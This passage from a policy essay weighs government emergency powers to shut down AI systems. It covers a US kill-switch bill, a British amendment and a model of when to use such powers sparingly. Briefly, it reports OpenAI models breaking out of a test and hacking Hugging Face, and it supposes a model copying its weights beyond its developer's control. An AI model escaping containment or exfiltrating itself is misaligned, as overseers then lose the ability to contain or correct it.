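The bill might not have applied to either of the two incidents its sponsors cite as reasons for it. The first was the jailbreak behind the June order. The bill's triggers cover what an AI system does, not what a person does to it, so the secretary would probably have had to wait until the jailbreak caused mass deaths or $100 million in damage. In the second, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended once the models reached another company's computers, but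 the bill's text does not settle this.

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), 86% of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down such AI systems. Voters could support that requirement without supporting a cabinet secretary's power to order a shutdown. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch itself as a danger.

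The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

### The British amendment

A British proposal would let ministers act earlier. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down AI systems or whole data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. Eleven MPs supported it, TechRound reports, but the government had not accepted it by May 2026. Operators would get notice where possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court. They would also have to hold emergency exercises, and to set up monitoring before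 restarting after an incident.

Ministers could act before an incident, which matters if the first one could be disastrous. Acting early would also give people more to argue about afterwards, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that a shutdown prevented. A data centre may serve many customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous system, so closing one could anger far more people than an order against a single model.

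### The argument for restraint

No one appears to have argued in print that governments should hold back in an AI crisis in order to keep their powers for a later one. The nearest argument is one that Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock discuss with Rozenshtein (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build up their capacity aggressively now, because nobody knows how capable or dangerous AI will become. That would keep options open by adding powers and staff, and it says little about how sparingly to use them. But the case for restraint can be assembled from earlier crises:

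1. If officials use emergency powers heavily in an AI crisis, legislatures or courts become more likely to curtail them.
2. The curtailment is still in force when another AI crisis comes.
3. Officials need the same powers in that crisis.
4. If officials hold back in the first crisis, they will still have the powers in the second.

Heavy use of emergency powers most clearly leads to curtailment when lawmakers object to a particular measure, as when Congress banned guarantees for money market funds. The comparisons between states after COVID-19 are much less conclusive. The June order has mostly prompted proposals for more federal authority. One is the AI Kill Switch Act. Another, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to new models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to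 Mandatory Access* (2026).

But the order was a mild test, since it affected one company's models for 18 days. If the government shut down every leading model for two months, the reaction would probably be stronger, because hospitals, software companies and researchers already depend on these systems, and many of them could afford lawyers and lobbyists. As the economy relies more on AI, a shutdown would cost more and probably provoke an even stronger reaction.

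Two agencies' experiences with the courts offer some support for keeping orders short. Commerce lifted its controls before any judge could rule on them, so it can still rely on its reading of the export law. The CDC, by contrast, renewed its eviction moratorium in 2021, and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency.

Some curtailments are hard to undo, like the 21-day limit in Pennsylvania's constitution. Others can be undone faster, but that may still be too slow for an AI emergency. Congress suspended its ban on money-fund guarantees within weeks in 2020, but an AI system spreading through computer networks might do most of its damage in days.

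A second AI crisis also might not call for the same powers. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but that order cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A government that saves its shutdown power for years could therefore face a danger that the power cannot stop.

On the other hand, losing even one power might be very harmful. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against a range of imagined crises. Some of the loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, and none of those 12 had a substitute. The researchers treat these results as illustrative because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed and had at most two ratings for each.

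The claim that restraint preserves a power is the weakest of the four. The Supreme Court treated the CDC's past restraint as a reason to rule against it. If a shutdown power goes unused for a decade, judges might likewise doubt that Congress meant it for anything large. Occasional small uses, such as suspending one dangerous account, might protect the power better than never using it. One official's restraint also does not bind the next, who may use the power heavily and provoke the backlash anyway.

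### Objections to holding back

The most serious objection to using the powers sparingly is that the harm from early inaction may be irreversible. If a model copies its weights to computers outside its developer's control, a later order to the developer will not recover them. Because AI is advancing quickly, the first crisis might also be the last one a government could contain, and saving the powers for a later crisis would then be pointless.

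Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments need to know who will act, and with what authority, well before a danger arrives. That is a good reason to grant powers early, but it justifies using them early only if officials can tell a dangerous case from a minor one. Commerce and Anthropic disagreed over that distinction in June.

Institutions can also lose credibility by failing to act. If officials had the power to stop a damaging attack and chose not to use it, the public might trust them less in the next crisis, and lawmakers might give the job to another agency. A disaster can also lead lawmakers to grant more power, as Congress did after the September 11 attacks, but no responsible official would let one happen for that reason.

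Restraint would also achieve little if legislatures curtail emergency powers mainly because of party politics, as Zhang and colleagues' study of the states suggests. AI has not divided the parties as COVID-19 did. The AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party, and members of both questioned Kessler in July. That could change quickly if one party's president shut down systems that the other party's voters relied on. If the opposition then limited the power because it distrusted the president, a milder order might not have prevented that.

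Finally, legislatures can restore powers they have taken away. This makes curtailment less harmful, but only if lawmakers agree that there is an emergency and can meet in time.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Let L1 and L2 be the harms at stake in the first crisis and a later one. Let p be the chance that the later crisis happens, and d the amount by which full use of the powers in the first crisis raises the chance of curtailment. Let b be the chance that the curtailment binds, meaning that it is still in force and officials have no good substitute.

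Suppose the powers would prevent the same share of the harm, e, in both crises. Using them fully now prevents e × L1. The expected loss later is p × d × b × e × L2. Because e appears on both sides it cancels, and full use pays when:

L1 > p × d × b × L2

If p is 0.5, d is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the threshold is 0.075, or 7.5% of L2. With $200 billion at stake in the later crisis, officials should use the powers fully if more than $15 billion is at stake in the first. The threshold is low because three uncertain things must all happen before restraint pays off. Other assumptions move it a long way:

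| Assumption | p | d | b | Threshold, as a share of L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| A later crisis is very likely | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.5% |
| Party politics drives most curtailment | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.25% |
| Legislatures restore lost powers quickly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Every value favours restraint | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43.2% |

L1 should include irreversible harm. If an unchecked first crisis had a one-in-ten chance of growing into a disaster as large as L2, this risk alone would add 10% of L2 to L1. With the starting values, that would be enough to justify full use of the emergency powers.

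Officials can also issue a short, narrow order instead of using their powers fully or doing nothing. Suppose such an order achieves 80% of the benefit of full use but raises the chance of curtailment by only 10 percentage points. The order is better than doing nothing when L1 exceeds about 3% of L2, and full use is better than the order only when L1 exceeds 25% of L2. If $200 billion is at stake in the later crisis, the short order is the best choice when the first crisis puts between about $6 billion and $50 billion at risk. The argument for restraint therefore supports short, narrow orders more strongly than it supports inaction.

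### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of the emergency measures. Suppose the first crisis would cause $20 billion of harm and the later one $200 billion, and the powers would prevent half the harm in each. Using the powers fully in the first crisis saves $10 billion at an expected later cost of $7.5 billion, a net gain of $2.5 billion. A shutdown that did more than that much damage to businesses and people's freedom would cancel the gain.

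Nobody can reliably measure the damage to freedom. The June order stopped people from using a lawful product because of their nationality, and a government that can switch off a company's models can also punish the company for its opinions. These concerns would be reasons to use emergency powers sparingly even if no backlash followed.

The formula also treats every curtailment that binds as a loss, but a limit would do good if officials would have misused the power in the later crisis. The powers may work better in one crisis than in the other. If inexperienced officials prevented only 20% of the harm in the first crisis but would prevent 60% in the second, the threshold would triple to 22.5%. And officials will have only a rough idea of L1 in the first days of a crisis, when they have to decide.

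### Powers borrowed from other laws

When officials use a general statute for an AI emergency, a backlash can also take away powers that have nothing to do with AI. Commerce also uses "is informed" letters to keep chipmaking equipment from buyers in China who may be involved in weapons programs. If Congress responded to the Anthropic order by requiring several departments to approve every such letter, Commerce would act more slowly in those cases as well.

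The bureau's budget is vulnerable in the same way. At the July hearing, the bureau sought to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

Courts and lawmakers sometimes block only the disputed use of a statute, as they did with the emergency tariffs and the money-fund guarantees. But officials who use a statute for a new purpose cannot know how narrow the response will be.

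With a law written for AI, most of the anger would fall on AI powers, and judges would have clearer evidence of what Congress had authorized. Lieu's office makes a related complaint that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. But the AI Kill Switch Act probably would not cover a jailbreak that had not yet caused great harm, so officials who wanted to stop one would still have reason to use the export rules.
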